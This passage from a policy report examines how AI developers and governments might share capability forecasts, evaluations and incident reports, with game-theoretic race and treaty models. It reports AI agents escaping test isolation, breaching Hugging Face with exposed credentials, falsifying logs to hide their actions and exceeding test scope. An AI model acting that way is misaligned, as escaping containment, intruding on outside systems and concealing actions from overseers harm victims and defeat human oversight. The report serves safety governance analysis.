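Two more models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. In May, AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Its February estimate had stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, which suggested that no one model had distorted the trend, but not that the trend would last. AISI also couldn't reliably measure how far the two new models had beaten the trend, because it had only six tasks of eight hours or more and the models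 solved nearly all of them.

AISI also wrongly expected that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy network. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said in an interview quoted by Engadget. The Jakarta Post reported that by December, AISI saw no evidence that the acceleration in cyber capabilities would slow.

METR's trend has changed partly because METR changed its test. In January it expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and switched testing software. GPT-5's measured time horizon rose by 55 per cent, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. Because newer models now looked better and older ones worse, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. That shortened the forecast time for a tenfold rise by about 115 days, although the models were the same. The longer trends have been steadier since then.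 Poleg, who charts METR's data on the website Old/New, gives doubling times of about 188 days over all years and 129 days since 2023, using data up to April.

Panels of forecasters can consider more than a trend line, but they have also underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey, open from 20 April to 11 May, in which forecasters predicted what METR's longest time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate would be by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

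| | Longest time horizon by the end of 2026 | Year in which it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Median superforecaster | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Median member of the public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, METR added Mythos Preview to its results, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's median forecast for the whole year, and a later model needed to do only 10 per cent better to pass the experts' median forecast.

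The experts had in effect predicted a doubling time of about seven months for the rest of 2026. AISI calculates from METR's data that the 80 per cent time horizon had been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that pace, it would have reached about 6 hours by the end of 2026 and 8 hours in early 2027. Experts who didn't expect 8 hours until 2030 were in effect predicting an average doubling time of at least 18 months. They may still be right that progress will slow, but the data showed little sign of it at the time.

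An older forecast missed by more. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. The tournament had 172 questions, so a few very unlikely outcomes would probably have come true even if the forecasters had judged the odds perfectly. Still, in all of these misses, progress came sooner than expected.

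### The lag before others catch up

The time it takes others to match a leading model also gives people notice. AISI describes this lag as preparation time for defenders. Once a company's private model can carry out some kind of attack, defenders have time to strengthen their systems before an open-weight model can carry it out too. Once that open-weight model is released, anyone can remove its safeguards, and its developer can't withdraw it.

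Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that between January and late May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the leading models. Its earlier estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Epoch combined many tests into one index, then measured, for each day, how long it had been since the leading model was no better than that day's best open one. It made a generous allowance for statistical error, counting an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of random resamples of the test results. If Epoch had required a higher score outright, the lag would have been six months.

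*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American institute CAISI, matches that model, released in June, with earlier American models. In May, CAISI (2026) published an estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open models, many subjects | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | About 8 months |
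| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all subjects | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber only | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |

A company that wants to defend its network should plan around the cyber figures, even if open models are further behind in other subjects. The general lag may be longer than Epoch's figure, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

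The lag also depends on how reliably a model has to succeed. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, significantly below the most recent leading models. It averaged 17 steps of a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. But it completed the attack at least once. An attacker who can try many times may need only one success, in which case Kimi K3 would be much closer to the leading models than the averages suggest.

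If the lag of four to seven months that AISI estimates for open models applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical on 1 September, an open model would match its cyber abilities between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps. Other leading companies can catch up much faster. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, from rival developers, both made their large jumps in April 2026. A company that held back alone might therefore delay a dangerous capability by only weeks.

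Outsiders usually date a model from its release, but the company may have used it privately for months. According to Inc. Russia, AISI warned in a letter that this was becoming more common and that companies might never release some of their strongest models. A company that announces a capability when it first finds it gives everyone else that extra time. OpenAI did something similar with its August announcement about Astra, 25 days before the Critical rating, explaining that it wanted the public and security specialists to know about a potential shift in capabilities.

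### What sharing forecasts adds

Developers who exchange only scores can't tell whether they expect the same future. One may extrapolate from data starting in 2019 and another from data starting in 2024, or they may agree on the trend but disagree about what level of capability is dangerous. If they exchange forecasts with the reasoning behind them, they can see where they disagree.

Developers could also exchange forecasts before they test a model. In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how fast progress would accelerate, and how society would change, if hypothetical tests of AI research ability gave certain results. If developers answered such questions in advance, each would know which results would worry the others, and all would find it harder to explain away an alarming result afterwards.

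Sharing evaluations can't remove all the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so the experts would still be unsure even if discussion settled every disagreement.

Governments already share some forecasts. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US jointly warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated "in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). Each government therefore knows that the other four have endorsed the same warning. The British agency, the NCSC, also publishes its own projections, including *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*,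 which covers threats up to 2028.

### When everyone shares the same mistake

Several forecasts can agree because they use the same data. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the original AI Futures Model relied on METR's time horizons to predict when AI would become so useful for coding that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using it. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel about METR's measure, and AISI compared its own trend with it. If METR's tasks turned out to be unrepresentative, all of these forecasts and comparisons would be less reliable. Adding more forecasts based on the same measure wouldn't help, just as adding tests doesn't help when they share the same errors.

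Suppose three developers expect danger in 294, 435 and 653 days, the three figures for a tenfold rise. They agree on the middle forecast and plan to have safeguards ready on day 435. If danger arrives on day 294, all three are 141 days late, including the developer that would have been ready on its own. Separate plans would hardly have been safer, because the other two developers would still have been late, and one late developer may be enough to cause the loss. The developers would do better to share the whole range and all prepare for day 294. If danger then arrived on day 653, their safeguards would have been ready almost a year before they were needed.

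### Whether a forecast should bind anyone

Developers could promise to act once an agreed forecast puts a dangerous capability less than, say, a year away. They would then have time to complete a safeguard that takes a year. If they waited until a test showed the capability, they would have no advance notice.

The main objection is that such forecasts are too uncertain to bind anyone. AISI cautions that its fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and that its evidence doesn't show when AI will reach any given threshold. A developer that wanted more time could also choose a trend line that shows slower progress. Starting the line in 2019 instead of 2024 would put the forecast date of a tenfold rise almost a year later.

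Developers could prevent that by agreeing in advance on the data, the starting year and the level of capability that counts. Anyone could then repeat the calculation, and the developers could update it after each new model. The forecast could still be inaccurate, but recent forecasts have mostly predicted slower progress than actually occurred, so their uncertainty is a poor reason to wait.

Future forecasts could instead overestimate progress. AISI's letter acknowledges that shortages of computing power or training data might slow progress, in which case developers would have acted too early. The harm would depend on what they had promised to do. A company that protects its model weights a year too soon has spent money early on something it will probably need anyway, but one that stops training a year too soon may lose its position to rivals and be harder to persuade next time. The current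 forecasts are good enough to justify starting on safeguards, but they give a much weaker case for stopping development.

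## Incident reports as evidence about danger

Incident reports describe what has already happened, unlike forecasts of what may happen if a trend continues. For a model to cause harm outside a test, it must be capable of that harm, safeguards must fail, and there must be an opportunity. Capability tests mostly measure whether the model can cause the harm, because the tester provides the other two conditions. In AISI's simulated networks, for example, the models faced no human defenders.

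In July 2026, all three conditions were present in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could attack computer systems. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The models got out and reached the internet. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that they found publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials, ran code on 41 of the company's production dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI describes the attack as an unintended result of the models' attempts to solve the test.

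A test could have shown that these models were able to break into a company, but it would not have shown that OpenAI's isolation would fail or that a real company had left credentials where the models could find them.

However, a single incident doesn't show how often incidents like it happen. Suppose a model succeeds in half of its attempts, its isolation fails in one run out of 100, and a real target is within reach in a tenth of those cases. It will then cause harm in one run out of 2,000. A developer that does 10,000 runs should expect five incidents, while one that does 100 runs with the same model will probably see none. To compare the two developers, outsiders would need to know how many runs each did, as well as how many incidents each had.

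OpenAI also says that the guardrails in its commercial products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. The incident is therefore weaker evidence about what customers could do with these models than about what could happen if someone stole the weights, since a thief could run the models without guardrails.

### How long incidents stayed hidden

Several other incidents came to light in 2026. Dashes mark missing dates.

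| Incident | When it happened | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July, by OpenAI | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| An OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare data portal | 18 June | By 10 September | — | — |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations during misconfigured tests | From April | By 30 July | — | 30 July |
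| Models go beyond the permitted scope of AISI's tests in 19 cases | July | By August | August, when AISI told OpenAI | — |

The Australian breach took 84 days to come to light. The earliest of Anthropic's breaches was at least 91 days old when the company disclosed it. At the fastest of METR's three rates, time horizons double in about 89 days, so a report that arrives this late describes much weaker models than those developers are working on.

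Hugging Face learned the truth much sooner, partly because it had noticed the attack itself. It announced the intrusion four days before OpenAI told it whose agents were responsible.

OpenAI had warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) reports that the company's models reached the open internet by 26 May, 46 days before the attack began, and that an internal team noticed. In early July, agents compromised an internal system and caused an outage. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. The company later acknowledged that some of the signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

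The May escape was a near miss. The models had shown they could get out and the isolation had failed, but the models had not yet attacked another company. If OpenAI had told other developers at the time, Anthropic might have checked its own tests, which had been going wrong since April. Anthropic disclosed its breaches nine days after OpenAI's public disclosure in July. The timing suggests that one company's report can lead another to look through its records, though it doesn't prove that this happened here.

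### What silence is worth

On 15 July, there were no public reports of any incident in the table, although at least three of the four had already begun. A short calculation shows that, under these conditions, a lack of reports is weak evidence that no incidents are happening.

Suppose a government thinks today's models are equally likely to be dangerous or safe. The chance of an incident within a year is 80 per cent if they are dangerous and 10 per cent if they are safe, since people make mistakes with safe models too. Developers notice half of all incidents and disclose half of those they notice, so the government hears about a quarter of them. After a year, it has received no reports.

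1. If the models are dangerous, the chance of a report was 80% × 25% = 20%, so the chance of silence was 80 per cent.
2. If they aren't, the chance of a report was 10% × 25% = 2.5%, so the chance of silence was 97.5 per cent.
3. The two possibilities were equally likely at the start, so the chance that the models are dangerous is now 80/(80 + 97.5), or about 45 per cent.

The quiet year has lowered the government's estimate by only five points. The result depends heavily on how complete the reporting is:

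| Share of incidents that the government hears about | Chance that the models are dangerous after a year without reports |
|---|---|
| 100% | 18% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 25% | 45% |
| 10% | 48% |

If a report does arrive, the estimate rises to 89 per cent in every row. This is because an incident is eight times as likely if the models are dangerous, and incomplete reporting reduces the chance of hearing about it by the same proportion whether or not they are. A government with poor reporting can therefore learn a lot from the incidents it hears about, but shouldn't feel reassured when it hears of none.

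Trends in incident reports also need careful interpretation. Reports may become more frequent because models are more dangerous, because developers run them more often, or because companies have started looking harder for incidents.

### Whether near misses narrow the range

The Hugging Face breach showed that AI developers had already built models that could attack a real company without anyone asking them to, at least when isolation failed. But the breach caused far less damage than expected from models beyond the danger threshold.

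In the earlier example, the best model is at 60 on a capability scale from 0 to 100, and danger begins somewhere between 50 and 90, with every level in that range equally likely at first. Over the next six months, there is a near miss but no catastrophe. The third column below gives made-up chances of this outcome, depending on where danger begins.

| Danger begins at | Probability before | Chance of a near miss but no catastrophe | Probability after |
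|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 (already passed) | 25% | 50% | 42% |
| 60–70 | 25% | 40% | 33% |
| 70–80 | 25% | 20% | 17% |
| 80–90 | 25% | 10% | 8% |

The near miss has changed the odds within the range but not the range itself, so danger could still begin anywhere from 50 to 90. If a developer wants to move from 60 to 70 and nobody has crossed the threshold yet, the chance that this step will cross it has risen from 33 to 57 per cent. That increase could be enough to change the developer's decision.

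Nobody knows the numbers in the third column. Someone who believes that agents will keep escaping from badly built test environments, whether catastrophe is near or far, would put nearly the same number in every row and so learn almost nothing from the near miss. Someone else may even find it reassuring, since the models escaped and no disaster followed. Two governments could therefore agree on every fact about the Hugging Face breach and still disagree about how close the danger is.

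Near misses would be more useful as evidence if developers said beforehand what they expected to see. Suppose several had agreed in April that a model breaching a real company would mean that danger was probably one or two generations away. In July they would all have had to revise their estimates or explain why they hadn't. The value of the evidence also depends on what failed. If a simple configuration mistake let the models out, the incident is mainly evidence about how careful that developer was, but if the models defeated strong isolation, it is stronger evidence about what other developers should expect from models of similar ability.

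### What developers must report

The European Union, California and New York have each passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to report some incidents.

| | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | What other developers learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights; the Code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" under the Act; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, with 5 for cybersecurity breaches | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing automatically |
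| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority such as the police | Anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 |
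| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Largely the same as in California | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Annual reports from that office |

These deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident, so a company that takes 84 days to notice a breach can still report on time. OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face breach on 19 July. If the breach had qualified under all three sets of rules, and New York's had already been in force, the reports would have been due on 22 July in New York, 24 July under the European Code and 3 August in California. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly on 21 July, before any of those dates. A shorter deadline would not have reduced the eight days OpenAI took to notice the breach.

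It is unclear whether the breach qualified in California. Nobody was hurt, so it would have to fall under the category for models that deceive their developers. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that the agents falsified logs to try to hide what they were doing. But the category excludes tests designed to bring out deception, and it requires the deception to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. The developer is the first to judge whether the risk was high enough.

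The May escape would have been even easier to leave out. Laws that define incidents mainly by the harm they cause will exclude many near misses, though reports of near misses are the most likely to arrive while there is still time to prepare.

None of these laws quickly makes an incident common knowledge among developers. A California summary might appear many months after the event and combine several cases. By then, a rival may have trained another generation of models without knowing what went wrong.

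### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Neither American nor Chinese agencies have a duty to tell the other country about the reports they receive. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to create a channel for AI incidents.

Talks between the United States and China in Switzerland in 2024 went badly because the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Later that year, however, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Officials revived the idea of an emergency channel in May 2026, when the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments.

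Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that in September the US and Chinese governments discussed AI for the first time within their regular trade consultations. The incident channel followed at the summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical, but the White House writes "super intelligence" where China writes "AI". InfoCom pointed out that the White House didn't say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would share.

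Experts have suggested different triggers for an incident report. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. With Triolo's trigger, the two governments would exchange many warnings before anyone was hurt, whereas with Chan's they might hear about danger only after it had caused serious damage.

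The channel could be useful even with the narrower definition. If an American company's agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, Beijing might think that Washington had ordered the attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says neither government currently has a clear way to assure the other that such an attack wasn't deliberate. A quick call could prevent retaliation, even if neither side learned much from it about where AI becomes dangerous.

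But the American government must learn of an incident before it can warn China. Triolo says both countries would need domestic rules that make major AI companies report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. California's law allows the state to pass reports to the federal government, but its deadline of up to 15 days is long for a hotline.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of serious incidents, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would help each side understand the other's incident reports. If China learned that an American model had escaped from a test environment, it would need to know how secure the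 environment was.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Xinhua's reported account is close to Bessent's but doesn't mention military decisions.

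The governments scheduled the next dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). The newspaper describes the channel as being for major AI emergencies, so near misses may fall outside it. In Caixin, Abiri (2026) argued shortly before the meeting that the two sides should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

### Mandatory or voluntary reports

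Companies may keep incidents quiet to avoid lawsuits or protect trade secrets, among other reasons, but a law can require them to report. If developers notice half of all incidents and disclose half of those, governments hear about 25 per cent. A law that made developers disclose every incident they notice would double that share to 50 per cent. In the earlier example, a year without reports would then lower the estimated danger from 50 to 39 per cent, instead of to 45.

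A company that must report every incident it finds has a reason to look less carefully. If the law led developers to notice only a quarter of incidents, governments would know no more than they did before it. A reporting duty therefore needs a monitoring duty too. Companies may also have their lawyers write the reports, and a report written only to satisfy the law may leave out details that other developers need.

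Pilots and other aviation staff in the United States have long been able to send NASA voluntary, confidential reports of problems that fall short of an accident. NASA removes identifying details and publishes safety lessons. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. This protection makes it easier to admit a mistake that nobody else has noticed. Similar protection in AI could have encouraged an engineer to report the May escape before anyone outside OpenAI was affected.

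Anonymity would be harder to preserve in AI because there are few leading developers. When OpenAI attributed 17 of AISI's 19 cases to "another lab", readers had only a handful of companies to guess from. A detailed description of an unreleased model could identify its developer immediately. If voluntary reports stop coming, that is also weak evidence of safety, since nobody can tell whether the incidents have stopped too.

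Mandatory reporting is better for events that are easy to define, such as a model leaving its test environment or entering an outside system without permission. The developer wouldn't need to decide whether catastrophic risk had increased, a decision in which a company can most easily persuade itself that nothing important happened. Protected voluntary reports would suit less clear-cut cases, such as a model that looks for a way out but doesn't find one.

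Under either system, the agency that receives a report could send the other developers a short version within days. They would need to know what the model did, which safeguard failed and roughly how many runs the reporting developer had done. The agency could leave out how the model did it, so the warning didn't also serve as instructions.

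## Why results are withheld, and when sharing them raises risk

Developers and governments have reasons besides the fear of misuse to keep test results private. They can ease some of these concerns by sharing less detail or waiting longer, but the results are then less useful to everyone else. A more basic objection is that, in some economic models, sharing could increase the danger even if every result were accurate.

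### Reasons to keep results private

Rivals can use an unreleased model's score to work out how far ahead its developer is and roughly when to expect the next product. To protect this commercial advantage, the developer could report only whether the model had reached an agreed threshold score. But if the threshold were 70, models that scored 20 and 69 would get the same result. Nobody could tell from the results that the second model was close to the threshold, or forecast when it would get there.

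A shared result can also become evidence in court. If a company records that its model can help novices make a weapon and then releases the model, victims of such a weapon could argue that the company knew the risk. Lawmakers could bar plaintiffs from using results that a company shared for safety reasons, but victims would then lose some of the best evidence of negligence, and companies would have a reason to label embarrassing documents as safety reports.

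American and European competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell. If four companies compared results for unreleased models and then all delayed releasing them, regulators might suspect a cartel. The companies could leave prices and release dates out of the exchange, or ask regulators for permission first. But getting permission takes time, and regulators would have to check that the companies weren't using safety as an excuse to avoid competing.

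Some tests use classified information. An institute that checks whether a model can output secret facts about nuclear weapons can't publish the questions, and even listing the model's correct answers would confirm that they were true. It could show the details to people with security clearance and give everyone else only the overall result. Developers without cleared staff would then struggle to fix any problem the test found, and foreign governments would have to accept the result without seeing the evidence.

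A result may also show others what is possible. A developer that hears of a rival's new capability knows that the research is worth funding, even without knowing the method. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) that this gives states a reason to hide even a proof of concept. American, Soviet and German physicists at first published major findings on nuclear fission, but American scientists started to conceal theirs around 1940, when a bomb began to look achievable. An AI developer could delay sharing its results until rivals had probably made the same discovery, but by then the results would describe outdated models.

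Companies could instead send their scores to a trusted intermediary, such as a government institute, which would announce only whether any company had passed an agreed threshold. If one had, and there were only two companies, the company below the threshold would know that the other had passed it. With five companies, each one below the threshold would know only that at least one of the other four had passed it. The intermediary would also become a target for spies.

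According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme to avoid isolation and retaliation, but a state may also reveal its strength to deter rivals, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their hydrogen bomb tests in 1952 and 1953.

### A race that knowledge makes more dangerous

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

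A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A higher μ means capability matters more and cutting corners matters less.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ.

1. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can draw level only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ.
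2. Winning the race that way would be worth s − Δ to the laggard.
3. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s.
4. The laggard therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition. If enmity is 0.5, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6, but a lead of 0.05 allows only 0.1, which leaves a 90 per cent chance of disaster. The risk is therefore very high when teams know they are close to each other.

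If each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can afford to be careful because they will probably win anyway, while weak ones gamble on cutting corners. A weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If the teams don't even know their own capabilities, none of them has a special reason to gamble. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
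|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but a company can hardly develop AI without learning what its models can do. Companies that already test their own models choose between the conditions in the last two columns. When enmity is 0.5, sharing lowers the risk if μ is 1 and raises it if μ is 2. The effect reverses at a μ of about 1.67.

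The number of teams can matter more than what they know. With five teams instead of two, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, the chances of disaster are 60, 67 and 67 per cent.

### When disclosure helps

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck. In their model of two states, the chance that a state wins depends on its lead in score and on how decisive the race is, which they call m:

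Chance of winning = 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead))

When m is 0, both sides are equally likely to win the race. A side with a lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time when m is 1, 73 per cent when it is 5, and 98 per cent when it is 20.

Disclosure can lower risk when states learn that they are far apart in capability, because they then compete less, but it can raise risk when they learn that they are close, because they then cut corners. The first effect is stronger when luck plays a large part, since cutting corners then adds little to a state's chance of winning. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and riskier when it is above 6. That threshold would differ for other values of μ and enmity.

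The harm from disclosure doesn't keep growing as the race becomes more decisive. For the same μ and enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for a race without luck give a 49.5 per cent chance of disaster whether capabilities are public or private.

There are historical examples of both effects. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States hurried its own satellite programme. One launch failed in December, and another reached orbit in January. Not knowing a rival's progress did harm in the race for the atomic bomb, which the United States built partly because it feared Germany would build one first. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since many other things influenced each government.

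Nobody has measured m, the decisiveness of the race, for AI. A race for customers isn't very decisive if rivals can match a new model within weeks, but a race to build self-improving AI could be if the winner pulled too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is better early in a technology's development and secrecy is better near the end. This is a problem for shared evaluations, because a warning is most valuable shortly before someone crosses the threshold, when the race may also be most decisive.

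In both models, a wide gap is reassuring because the laggard stops competing. *Safety Not Guaranteed* similarly finds that a moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Patell and Guest (2026) warn in *Demonstrating Restraint* that other states might attack to prevent a large American lead in AI if they saw it as a threat to their survival. Test scores that revealed such a lead could therefore be dangerous even if they discouraged rivals from racing. *The IAEA Solution* analyses one possible response, a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

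Players in the race models can't agree to stop, so they can't use what they learn about each other to check that everyone is keeping an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that such an agreement needs.

### Learning before signing a treaty

In some treaty models, better information does harm even though countries can make agreements. *Learning and international environmental agreements* (Kolstad and Ulph, 2008) models identical countries that choose first whether to join a treaty and then whether to pollute. Treaty members make the second choice together, based on what is best for them as a group.

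Suppose ten countries each gain $100 by polluting, and each polluter costs every country either $22 or $52, with equal odds. If the damage is $52, two members are enough to make restraint worthwhile, because each member's restraint saves the pair $104. Neither will leave, because the other would then start polluting too. A third country has no reason to join, since the first two will hold back without it. If the damage is $22, it takes five members to make restraint worthwhile. Countries that never learn the figure act on the average, $37, so they need three members.

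| When countries learn the damage | Treaty members | Average result for all ten countries |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 | −$1,890 |
| Before they decide whether to join | 5 if damage is low, 2 if it is high | −$1,980 |
| After joining, but before deciding whether to pollute | 2 | −$2,280 |

Learning before joining makes the countries worse off because the treaty shrinks when the danger is greatest. The countries are identical throughout and all suffer the same damage, so the treaty doesn't shrink because they discover that their interests differ.

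Differing interests do cause the problem in one case in Finus and Pintassilgo (2010), *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*. In the model, each country chooses how much to cut its emissions, and each further cut costs more than the last. If the countries know the total benefit of cutting emissions but not who will receive most of it, three of them sign a treaty. If they find out who will benefit most before signing, countries that expect little from the treaty won't share its cost, so only the two that benefit most sign, or none if there are only three countries.

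The result is different if the countries all benefit equally but don't know by how much. Three countries sign whether or not they learn the amount first, but learning it first lets them cut more when cuts are worth more, so they do better on average.

Payments between members can also offset the harm from learning who benefits. With payments, the treaty again has three members if there are up to eight countries, and usually more than three if there are nine or more. With ten or more countries, the group is better off learning before signing than not learning at all. *Uncertainty and climate treaties* (Dellink and Finus, 2012) used a richer climate model with payments between regions and also reached more positive conclusions about learning.

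The two treaty models give different results for the effect of learning the size of a common danger, partly because in one model countries can only pollute or stop, while in the other they can adjust their efforts. Stopping a training run is more like the choice in the first model, and spending more on safeguards is more like the choice in the second. Damage rises steadily in both models, so neither covers the benefit of narrowing the range where a threshold might lie.

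### Rivals' positions and the common danger

The race models vary only what the teams know about each other's capabilities. In these models, every team already knows how safety effort affects the chance of disaster, so no team can learn that AI is more dangerous than it thought. The models therefore support withholding information about who is ahead, but not evidence about where danger begins.

AI evaluations often reveal both, but not always to the same degree:

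| What developers share | What rivals learn about each other's positions | What everyone learns about the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Named scores for unreleased models | A great deal | Little, unless other evidence links the scores to harm |
| A trial of how much public models help novices | Almost nothing new | How the scores of those models relate to real harm |
| Pooled trials of unreleased models, without names | That somebody has reached a certain level | How the scores of newer models relate to real harm |
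| An incident report without the developer's name | Something, because there are few developers | Which safeguards failed, and with what result |

Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial gave evidence about danger without revealing anything about a company's next model. But by the time such a trial ends, companies have stronger models. Somebody has to test those models to find out whether they are dangerous, and a worrying result shows that at least one company has reached that level of capability.

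Developers can therefore learn much about where danger begins without learning who is closest to it. But they can't coordinate on that evidence alone, because each also needs to know that the others are holding back. An intermediary could confirm that every member was still below an agreed threshold, which would reveal much less than a ranking. A company just below the threshold wouldn't know whether its nearest rival was close behind or far behind, so it would have less reason to rush.

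Evidence about danger can still divide the parties if it shows that they face different risks. Suppose tests found that AI attacks worked mainly against old power grids. Countries with new grids might lose interest in an agreement, as countries that expected little benefit did in Finus and Pintassilgo's model. The others could offer them money or technology to stay.

### False and selective reports

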